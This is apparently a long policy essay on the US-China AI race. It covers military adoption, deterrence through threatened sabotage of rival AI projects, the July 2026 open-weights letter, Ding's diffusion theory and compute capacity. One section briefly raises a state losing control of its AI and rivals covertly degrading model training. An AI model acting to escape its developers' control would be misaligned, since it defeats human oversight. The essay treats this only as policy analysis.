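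Armed forces also adopt software slowly. According to Graylin, the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work, and it reportedly planned its recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. If so, an American lead of a few months over China would have disappeared well before commanders could use it. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays. A determined government could shorten the process in an emergency, but it would then be using a weapon that nobody had properly tested.

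Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon remove any advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict the outcome, and compare people who make predictions to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

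A supporter of the lead can answer that governments guard against dangers they cannot prove. Bauschard accepts much of this, and thinks it would be reckless for the United States to give up AI development and hope that its adversaries did the same. The need to guard against such dangers justifies keeping up with China and building defences against what Chinese systems can do, but it is a weaker argument for dominance, because a larger lead may bring its own dangers.

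### How a bid for dominance could provoke rivals

If superintelligence would put every other country at its owner's mercy, those countries have a strong reason to stop anyone from building it, and Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this point. A state that hurries could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to threaten its rivals' survival. In either case, the rivals may prefer sabotage to waiting. They could secretly degrade a model's training, attack the data centre with malware or, in the extreme, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, and want states to keep it stable by making clear in advance what would trigger an attack, building data centres far from cities,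 and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that governments have considered such attacks before, as when the United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They still want states to compete by adopting AI in their armies and economies and making more chips at home, but not to try to seize sole control.

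Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma in any American project to build superintelligence first. If spies can get in, China can keep pace by stealing the results. If they can't, China may attack before the project is finished. America could escape the dilemma if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. Secrecy might also work, but a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips and researchers would be hard to hide. Otherwise, China would hold off attacking only if it believed it had a good chance of winning, and the race would then be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

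There are reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not stop a programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research. An attack becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. Even then, sabotage would probably delay a programme more than end it, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The paper adds that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

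A rival could also respond by speeding up. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is visibly racing to superintelligence, but they fear it will start if it believes the United States is doing so. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the rhetoric of the AI race. He concluded that the story of a China bent on reaching superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may believe this story, and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Graylin thinks AI laboratories and their investors promote the story because they want lighter regulation and more government money.

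This is a good reason to check who is describing the threat, but it does not settle what China intends. Most of the evidence that China is not racing comes from its government's public statements and actions, whereas Amodei is worried about a secret programme. K3 also shows that Chinese companies can get close to the frontier whether or not their government has decided to race. Still, the example in which holding back carried a 20% risk treated that figure as fixed, and if American racing makes a Chinese programme more likely, the United States is partly causing the risk.

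### Whether a lead would make AI safer

Some advocates want a lead because it would allow more time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage to do extra safety work at the critical moment. Amodei has since written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

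Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety. The Trump administration, they write, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence is properly aligned, and has cited competition as a reason not to regulate. Vance's speech supports their claim. The government's conduct in 2026 is more mixed. It temporarily restricted Anthropic's strongest models, and Amodei wrote in July that he was heartened by its move towards mandatory testing. But a lead only makes it possible to slow down, and a government that fears losing its lead may never decide to do so.

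A lead could also endanger the democracy that holds it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over everyone else at home, and make a coup much easier. Amodei shares this worry and would not fully entrust such AI to either governments or companies. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and subjecting those used elsewhere to legislation and to control by courts and senior human overseers. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could work out such protections during a race, because it would be building the system quickly, in secret and without public input.

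## The case for open weights as a way to compete

Many American companies think a country that wants to stay ahead in AI should encourage its developers to publish good models, so that businesses everywhere build on them. On this view, the country whose models are most widely used wins, even if a rival keeps a somewhat better model to itself. So far, Chinese companies have had more success with this approach than American ones, and their success nearly led the US government to restrict it.

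### The limits Washington considered

In July 2026 American companies had reason to think the government would respond to Kimi K3 by restricting open models. Axios reported on 20 July that, besides the Entity List and liability plans, officials had considered draft Commerce Department rules that would have used the department's supply-chain powers against Chinese models, and an advisory to discourage companies from using them. Some opponents of such plans in 2025, such as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left.

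Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on weights that anyone can download. But the government may not need one. A source told Axios to expect something "slower and more durable": procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. These measures would probably work best on large companies, which have government contracts and reputations to lose.

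Putting a developer on the Entity List may also achieve less than supporters hope. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has been on the list since January 2025, yet *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that its GLM-5 set new records for open models. Ngor Luong is an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AI.

The administration has since done little. In August it agreed a framework under which companies can volunteer closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework left out open models, and quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. By November officials were discussing a milder measure, which would make companies state on their websites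 which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as a "name and shame" campaign. Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support. One of the government's own websites had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model for dangerous capabilities and allowing only those that pass into the American market. This is close to what Amodei wants, and it would treat a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed one alike.

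### Who signed the July letter

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July, four days after the Axios report. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft coordinated it. It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) observed that the three biggest names missing were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies that would gain most from a crackdown.

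Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic had still not signed, and had published Amodei's statement instead.

Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing and would gain from wider use of almost any model. Some also rely on Chinese models. The delivery company DoorDash signed the letter, and its co-founder has said it sends some internal tasks to Kimi. SpaceX has bought Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and built Cursor's Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Two US House committee chairmen have written to DoorDash, Anysphere and the home-rental company Airbnb as part of an investigation into American use of Chinese AI.

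The letter's signatories call for American leadership and never mention China, yet the restrictions then under discussion would have fallen mainly on Chinese models. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, notes that China currently dominates the field in which the signatories want America to lead. A reader could agree that American open models are valuable and still want to keep Chinese ones out. To oppose restrictions on both, the signatories also need to argue that American companies will build better products if they can use the best open model, whoever made it.

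### What the signatories claim

The letter's simplest claim is that open weights widen access. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems and use small, specialised ones for everything else. In a comparison by Luong in early 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. But a closed developer can also sell small, cheap models, and free weights are of little use to a university without chips to run them. The signatories partly concede this by also asking the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute.

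Their claim about competition explains why prices might stay low. If anyone can run a model, cloud companies have to compete to sell it, and so do the makers of chips and applications. The several companies that offered K3 on its first day are an example. Competition between hosts does not by itself produce new models, though, and somebody still has to pay for the next round of training. (Whether releasing weights pays is a separate question.)

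The signatories also say that open weights give customers control, because a company with its own copy can keep its data in-house, retrain the model and change supplier without losing what it has built. Thomson Reuters, the information company, substantially retrained Alibaba's Qwen to meet its own standards and runs it entirely on its own systems. Airbnb uses a few Chinese models, but only through American hosts that keep its data separate. This is the best supported of the claims because it follows from having the weights, but it has limits. John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen behind the House investigation, argues that some risks remain when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own machines. Luong lists two that would come with the weights: the models may censor some topics, and American government testers found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable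 American ones.

The signatories' most ambitious claim is that American leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector. (The next section discusses the theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.) Their precedent is open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and much of the American military's work. But open-source software also helped countries that wanted to stop relying on American suppliers. In the early 2000s, for example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, based on free software, to replace Microsoft Windows. An open ecosystem also doesn't address Amodei's main fear. If the Chinese army had a secret model that could disable American defences, widespread use of open models in places like American hospitals would not protect the country.

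The letter ends by defending distillation, which surprised Willison. The signatories call it a normal technique and want targeted legal remedies for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The White House similarly distinguishes ordinary distillation from covert copying. OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, even though their own models are obvious targets.

### How a free model could bring influence abroad

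A developer earns nothing directly when somebody downloads its weights, so the argument for national advantage depends on downloads leading to demand for the country's other products. The expected sequence, according to Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*, is that developers adopt a free model, write tools and documentation for it and get used to working with it, which makes it easier for the next developer to choose. Demand for Chinese cloud platforms, chips and engineering services can then follow. Google did something similar by giving away its Android phone software, which secured its commercial power elsewhere. Nvidia is trying an American version with its open-weight Nemotron 3 model, which it designed to run on its own chips.

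There is plenty of evidence for the early part of this sequence but much less for the sales at the end. Airbnb's use of Qwen brings business to the American companies that host the model, and Thomson Reuters runs its copy itself. Releasing a model that runs well on anybody's hardware is a poor way to sell one's own hardware. The sequence is more plausible in countries with few data centres, where a government might buy a single package of a model, the chips to run it and the services of engineers to maintain it. According to a 2025 assessment in War on the Rocks, China appeared intent on embedding its technology in developing countries in this way, and arguably had a head start.

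A country can also gain influence without sales. Political scientists call the ability to attract other countries, rather than threaten or pay them, soft power. Gardels reports in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, worries that American developers are letting China gain this influence by selling mostly closed and expensive models. Daniels and Dohmen want Washington to respond by increasing support for American open models, adjusting export controls, and encouraging companies to use permissive licences. Permissive licensing may matter more than the number of releases. According to Luong, American organisations had released 622 open models by the end of 2025 and Chinese organisations 337, but Chinese organisations released more models without restrictions on use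 in 2025.

Luong argues that if most developers start from Chinese models, China will shape the design, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) treats this influence as one of five reasons for releasing the models. The others include the wish to undermine American developers' income and the low cost of training with the help of distillation.

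Open weights also give a country less power over users than closed models do. Beijing cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that already runs on an American server, whereas Washington could order an American company to cut off foreign customers of its closed models. Users of an open model do depend on its developer for new versions, but a Chinese ban on future releases would hurt them slowly, leaving them time to look for another supplier. This dependence is weaker than American hawks suggest when they warn that China is getting companies "hooked" on its models.

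### The two loops

Luong's paper is the most detailed account of how open models might strengthen China at home. It describes two feedback loops, one in software and one in factories.

In the software loop, a company publishes a model, other developers adapt it and share the results, and everyone's next model improves. Alibaba released Qwen, for example, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, retrained one version to write captions for videos. In late 2025 that small model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face. DeepSeek used another version of Qwen to make a compact model that it says beats OpenAI's o1-mini. Neither company had to pay for the initial training, which is especially useful in a country short of chips.

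In the factory loop, a manufacturer deploys a model and collects data from its machines. It uses the data to improve the model, which can then be used for more tasks that produce more data. Little of this data is on the internet, so a foreign competitor could not simply gather it. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong that used AI and high-definition cameras to inspect products. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

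Small models connect the two loops because the software loop supplies them and factories adapt them. A model that spots scratches on a metal part does not need to know law or chemistry, and it can run on modest hardware. Researchers at Nvidia argue that small models can do most of the routine work inside AI agents for a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. American export controls on advanced chips barely affect the process of supplying and adapting small models, and Luong concludes that the controls may target the wrong part of the competition.

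The evidence for the software loop is good, because anyone can see which models developers build on. The factory loop is more of a forecast. A saving of $140,000 is small for a factory, and the example does not show that data from Guangdong improved a model anywhere else. Manufacturers have good reason to keep such data private, which would stop the benefits from spreading. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

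It is also unclear how much of the factory loop depends on openness. A manufacturer in Ohio or Bavaria can download the same Qwen model and train it on data from its own production line. If China gains more from this, it will mainly be because it has more factories and its government subsidises AI in them. However, the exchange is also lopsided because Chinese developers learn from what foreigners do with their models, while Chinese law restricts the data that can leave the country.

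### How widely people use Chinese open models

Stanford HAI explains that people can run open models on any suitable machine, so no single source can show who uses them. Researchers rely on partial measures. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models, mainly through downloads from Hugging Face and counts of derivatives, which are models adapted from other models. Hugging Face (2026) published its download shares in the spring, and Constellation Research quotes the derivative counts from Hugging Face's August report. Hugging Face, Lambert and Brand all have a stake in the subject. Hugging Face and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, signed the July letter, and Lambert and Brand's ATOM Project campaigns for American open models.

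| Measure | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of leading open models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Chinese models overtook American ones in summer 2025, and the gap then widened | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of downloads on Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% Chinese, the largest share of any country | Hugging Face |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | Up to August 2026 | 151,448 from Qwen; 82,506 from Google's models | Constellation Research |
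| Tokens processed through OpenRouter | October 2026 | Chinese models in the top three places | AsiaOne |
| Visits to the websites of leading chatbots | August 2025 | 93% to American models | Luong |

The figures consistently show Chinese companies leading in open models, but they are less precise than they look. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count. Models with no clear home country make up about half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so China's share depends on how analysts treat them. Downloads also don't reliably measure use, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while another company downloads it once and serves a million customers.

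OpenRouter's figures are better in one respect, because they measure work that models actually did. But its customers are mostly developers who want to choose between many models, and the figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Evidence on American companies is weaker still. Luong repeats a rough estimate by one partner at Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. The named examples, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, show only that some well-known companies use Chinese models for some tasks, and Airbnb says its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

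Among ordinary users, American companies were far ahead when Luong wrote. ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, and DeepSeek's had 451 million. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) explain in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that lower prices did not help Chinese companies much here because most people use free versions. They also doubt that Chinese diplomacy has much effect on which chatbot people choose. China's lead among people who build with AI had therefore not yet extended to ordinary users.

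### Whether users stay

The developers who chose Chinese models could switch again. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, Jane Munga argues that African developers choose models for their cost, availability and the freedom to adapt them. Many have turned to Chinese open models for those reasons, but Munga warns against reading this as "choosing China".

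Munga's main example is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, then used Google's Gemma, an American open-weight model, for newer work. The small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen but needed less compute to run. They could also fit on a phone and handle speech, which matters where fewer people can read. The Ukrainian government also chose Gemma for its national language model, and wrote in its contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box."

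These examples support the letter's case for American open models but weaken the larger claim about lasting influence. If Google could win back a Ugandan developer with a more suitable model, Alibaba's lead in downloads does not give it a permanent hold on the market, and an American lead wouldn't either. The customer control that the signatories present as a benefit also lets customers leave. Tools written for one model and a team's experience with it do make switching harder, though two cases can't show how strong these ties usually are. But Qwen gained 180 to 210 new derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so it was still attracting developers much faster than such examples suggest it was losing them.

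### What rivals can do with a published model

A country that publishes a model also gives it to its competitors. DeepSeek made some of the smaller versions of R1 by retraining Meta's Llama 3. Luong writes that by late 2025, reports suggested Meta would keep its next main model closed, partly because it worried that Chinese developers had used Llama to catch up. However, AsiaOne lists Meta's Muse Glimmer among the American open models available in November 2026, so Meta has not abandoned open weights altogether. American companies have also benefited from Chinese research, which Cursor used to build Composer 2.

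Supporters of openness can reply that both countries gain and that the more inventive one will gain more. This is plausible for ordinary business software but less comforting for the strongest models, because a country that is ahead has more to give away than it can expect to receive. The signatories do not ask anyone to publish their best model, and OpenAI and Google have shown no sign of doing so. In practice, the American strategy would be to keep the best models closed and release others good enough for the rest of the world to build on.

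American open models would have to compete with Chinese ones. Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier, and in July Axios described powerful American alternatives as "limited at best". An American open model that trailed K3 by a year would attract few developers, however permissive its licence. An American company would therefore have to release a model near the level of those that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for.

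## The case that building at scale matters more than being first

Publishing a good model makes a country's hospitals, shops and factories more productive only if people there find uses for it and someone supplies the computing power to run it. People who doubt that the race to the frontier will matter much are usually thinking of one of these two tasks, and they tend to call either one "scale".

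The case for scale over being first combines two claims. One is that spreading AI through an economy matters more than inventing it. The other is that the capacity to build and serve AI, meaning chips, electricity and data centres, matters more than releasing a model before anyone else. A country can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. Its businesses might use AI widely but rent all of it from abroad, or it might own half the world's data centres while most of its businesses make little use of AI.

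### Ding's theory of technological leadership

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the claim about spreading AI into a theory of how great powers rise. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, distinguished a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread breakthroughs through the economy, wherever they came from. Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to innovation capacity.

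Ding's theory depends on the difference between general-purpose technologies and leading sectors, which are new industries that grow very fast, such as cotton textiles in the 18th century or electric cars today. Many scholars have assumed that the country with the strongest leading sectors becomes the dominant power. Ding instead emphasizes general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries, and bring their benefits only after those industries have made inventions and changes of their own. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, he distinguished the two by saying that advances in AI will change how companies make electric cars, while advances in electric cars will do little for AI.

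Electricity shows why the benefits of a new technology take so long to arrive. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone, which gained them little. Productivity rose only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Every industry had to make similar changes, and most of the people who made them were not inventors.

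For this reason, Ding puts the most weight on widely taught engineering skills. "It is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most," he has written. An engineering discipline turns the techniques of a few pioneers into standard methods, so a business can adopt a technology without working everything out for itself. Mechanical engineering did this for machinery, electrical engineering for electricity and computer science for computers. For AI, Ding has in mind people who could not train a frontier model but can adapt an existing one for an insurer or a machine shop.

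### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding tests the theory on three periods. He describes them most fully in an interview, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology.

Ding credits Britain's success in the first industrial revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole economy, whereas popular histories credit cotton mills and inventors such as James Watt. France also produced many of the major breakthroughs, but Britain had more machinists and mechanics with the practical knowledge to install the new machines in one trade after another, so it industrialised faster than France or the Netherlands.

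Between about 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Its advantage was in interchangeable manufacturing, which means making parts so uniform that any one of them fits any copy of the product. The method spread across industries, including those that made sewing machines and bicycles. American universities helped by training mechanical engineers all over the country, not only at elite institutions. Germany might have seemed the likelier challenger to Britain, since it had the most advanced chemical industry and America's best chemistry students went there for their doctorates.

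The third case is Japan's failed challenge to the United States. In the late 1980s, one poll found that more Americans were worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. Japan dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and its productivity had risen from about 30% of the American level to 90% or 95% (Ding has given both figures), but then it stalled. Ding argues that Japan led in the wrong things. It was slower than the United States to put computers to use across the economy, especially in services, partly because it had too few software engineers. Its education ministry controlled the software curriculum and concentrated on a few centres of excellence, and its immigration rules kept foreign engineers out. American universities could set up whatever courses they liked and drew students from around the world.

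These cases fit the theory well, but there are only three, and each has other possible explanations. Ding accepts, for example, that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation. Beyond these cases, he points to the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite and by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. Yet its planned economy could not get new technology into ordinary firms. One study he cites found that signs that knowledge was spreading, such as the number of books published about a technology, predicted later productivity growth better than research spending and patents did. Another estimated that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

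That last figure also points to a condition that may not hold for AI. Britain and the United States were close to the frontier and could learn freely from whoever was ahead. The Americans who studied in Germany, for example, took German chemistry home. A country cannot adopt chips that nobody will sell it, or a closed model whose owner denies it access. The more governments restrict AI, the more a country may need to invent for itself.

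Ding would prefer few restrictions on the spread of AI. He calls the current American approach "Fortress America" and thinks it is mistaken because no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself. He wants the United States to "run faster" instead by funding AI courses at community colleges, giving small businesses access to compute and helping them learn from more advanced firms. He also worries that export controls might be effective enough to stall China's growth, which could make it more dangerous than a stable China.

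### What the theory leaves out

Ding told the senators that his argument concerned economic competition and had "less bearing on" other ways AI could affect national security. He named prestige, control of supply chains and military power as areas where it may be right to care most about who invents something first. His theory therefore does not address Amodei's fear of a secret Chinese military model, because a cyberweapon that can shut down a rival's power grid needs only one user.

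Ding thinks diffusion matters to armies too, since a force can be the first to own a new weapon and still take years to equip its units with it. He also considers economic strength the form of power a state can most easily convert into others, including military strength. But that conversion takes decades, and people who want to keep a lead are worried about the next few years.

### How a worse model can produce a larger gain

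A country with a worse model can gain more from AI if its businesses use the model more widely. In a hypothetical example, one country has a model that saves 20% of the labour on any task it is used for, but businesses use it for only a tenth of the country's work, so the saving across the economy is 2%. A second country's model saves only 15%, but businesses there use it for three tenths of all work, so that country saves 4.5%, more than twice as much.

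Fast self-improvement could reverse the ranking. Suppose models in the first country begin to do AI research, and the saving on each task doubles to 40% and then to 80%, while the second country keeps its old model. The first country would then save 8% of its labour, and the second would still save 4.5%. Because the second country uses AI three times as widely, the ranking changes once the better model saves more than three times as much on each task as the worse one, which here means more than 45%.

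How long the reversal lasts depends on how soon the second country can get a similar model. With a model that saved 80% of the labour on each task, the second country would save 24% of its labour overall and be further ahead than it was at the start. Even a perfect model cannot save more than 10% of a country's labour if businesses use it for only a tenth of the work. To stay ahead, the first country would need models that were both better and easier to adopt, perhaps because they could integrate themselves into a business. If businesses came to use them for half of all work, an 80% saving on each task would save 40% of the country's labour.

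So people who accept Ding's theory and people who believe in a decisive lead can agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how fast the numbers in it can change. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the belief in "fast takeoffs", or sudden leaps to very powerful AI, caught on among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release. Ding has said that this belief is the main objection he hears from national security officials.

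### Whether AI will take decades to spread

Ding says that general-purpose technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society, and he expects AI to be slow as well. Even if AI systems help to build better ones, he thinks the commercial side will be "a little messier", because people will have to supervise the systems and businesses will have to reorganise. But he says that everyone is guessing on this subject, including him. He reasons from past technologies, while his critics reason from what they see inside AI companies, and he would like governments to listen to both.

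He said so in December 2024, when AI did far less of the work at AI companies than it does now. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because most businesses already have the computers and internet connections they need to use it. More importantly, people had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas an AI agent can already write much of the software that connects it to a company's records. This is a problem for the core of Ding's theory, because the number of engineers a country's universities have trained matters less if businesses can use AI to do engineering work. Ding partly concedes this, saying that adopting AI agents may turn out to be mostly a matter of communicating with them well.

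Still, many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies had little to do with a shortage of engineers. Workers protected their skills, managers protected their departments, and factories had old machines with years of use left. AI agents do not remove any of these obstacles, and regulators and voters may add others if many people lose their jobs at once. It seems reasonable to expect AI to spread faster than electricity but more slowly than it improves, though that is a wide range.

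### Which country is better at spreading AI

In 2023 Ding advised the Senate to "keep calm", because China had what he called a diffusion deficit. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the American average of 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. American firms were also more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing in 2018. In the United States, 159 universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, which Ding treated as a minimum standard for teaching AI, compared with 29 in China.

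Some of these measures are weak. The averages depend on which indicators Ding put in which group, and conference papers are an odd way to measure whether a university can train ordinary engineers. All the data predate ChatGPT. Ding testified that China was years, not months, behind in language models, which is no longer true. This doesn't refute his theory, which is about adoption, but it suggests that assessments of China go out of date quickly.

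The clearest change is in factories. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. A Chinese ministry expected more than 60% of the country's large manufacturers to be using AI in some form by the end of 2025.

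Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, reaches a different conclusion from Ding's. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article, Kahl (2026) rejects the Trump administration's picture of a contest with one finish line and one winner. He sees several contests at once: over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards the world uses, and over putting AI into robots, vehicles, factories and weapons. Leading in one does not guarantee leading in the others. Kahl thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies provide the most advanced AI services and Chinese companies lead in cheaper technology and in machines that use AI.

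Like Bauschard, Kahl stresses that somebody still has to make whatever AI invents. He gives the example of a new wonder drug in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), and says that China is most likely to "completely eat our lunch" in manufacturing. He adds that China's ageing population makes its government more comfortable with replacing workers than American politicians are likely to be. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Brookings, 2026) similarly puts the United States ahead in software and China ahead in physical machines.

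Ding's theory suggests a reason to doubt how much China's robots matter. Japan also had superb factories in the 1980s, but it fell behind because the rest of its economy did not keep up. Ding makes this comparison when discussing China's success with electric cars. Whether it applies to AI depends on how much Chinese and American shops, banks, clinics and small firms use AI and what they gain from it. Neither robot counts nor a ministry's estimate that covers only large manufacturers measures this.

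Kahl and Ding also disagree about policy. Kahl sees some value in being first. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre write that the first mover's advantage "may not prove decisive" as good models become easier to get, but they still want strict export controls to protect the American lead. They would add tax credits for industrial AI, retraining for workers who lose their jobs, and help for poorer countries that want American technology. They would also have Washington share information about AI accidents with Beijing. In his January article, Kahl criticised the decision to sell China Nvidia's second most powerful chip, the H200, because it could help Chinese companies spread their products around the world.

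### Who has the capacity to build and serve AI

A country that wants to use AI widely needs enough computing capacity to run it. China's government wants AI applications, agents and devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027, a vague but ambitious target. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents working on long tasks use so much compute that China cannot spread them widely without many more data centres. Some of the figures below come from their study. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals recent spending from the company reports of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, does the same for Alibaba and Tencent.

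| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, July to September 2026 | Over $210 billion (four companies) | About $20 billion (two companies) | Fitzgerald; 金融界 |
| Share of the world's AI compute, April 2025 | 75% | 15% | Goujon and colleagues |
| AI chips made in a year | 6 million Nvidia Blackwell chips shipped in the year to autumn 2025 | Between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Huawei Ascend chips possible in 2027 | Goujon and colleagues |
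| Data centres that available electricity could run in 2030 | Less than 140 gigawatts | 280 gigawatts with American chips, or the equivalent of 110 with Chinese ones | Goujon and colleagues |

The spending figures leave out ByteDance, which is privately owned, as well as Huawei, the Chinese telephone companies, and Oracle and other American companies. They also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But the ratio of about ten to one agrees with what Goujon and colleagues found for data centres alone in 2025. In 2022 and 2023 it had been five to one.

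Higher spending does not always add capacity. Alibaba spent 60% more than a year earlier and cited higher component prices as one reason. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data centres late.

China's main shortage is in chips. The higher estimate for Huawei assumes that half of the chips it produces work and that half of China's advanced capacity goes to AI. Even then, Huawei would need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips require. Two South Korean companies and one American company control the market for this memory, and American rules forbid selling it to China. A Chinese company planned to start mass-producing it in 2026 but has not yet shown that it can. The United States also depends on foreign manufacturing, because Nvidia only designs its chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them.

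China's advantage is in electricity. It has been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run less than half the time. Huawei's systems need 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing, which cancels out much of the advantage. Even so, Goujon and colleagues conclude that China would have enough power to match all the AI compute in the United States in 2030. They estimate what the grid could supply, not what anyone plans to build, and the extra power matters only if China can make the chips. The United States has plenty of chips on order but faces long waits for permits, grid connections and turbines.

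China also refines most of the materials that both sides need. It produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the optical fibre that links chips inside a data centre. In 2023 it restricted germanium exports in response to American chip controls.

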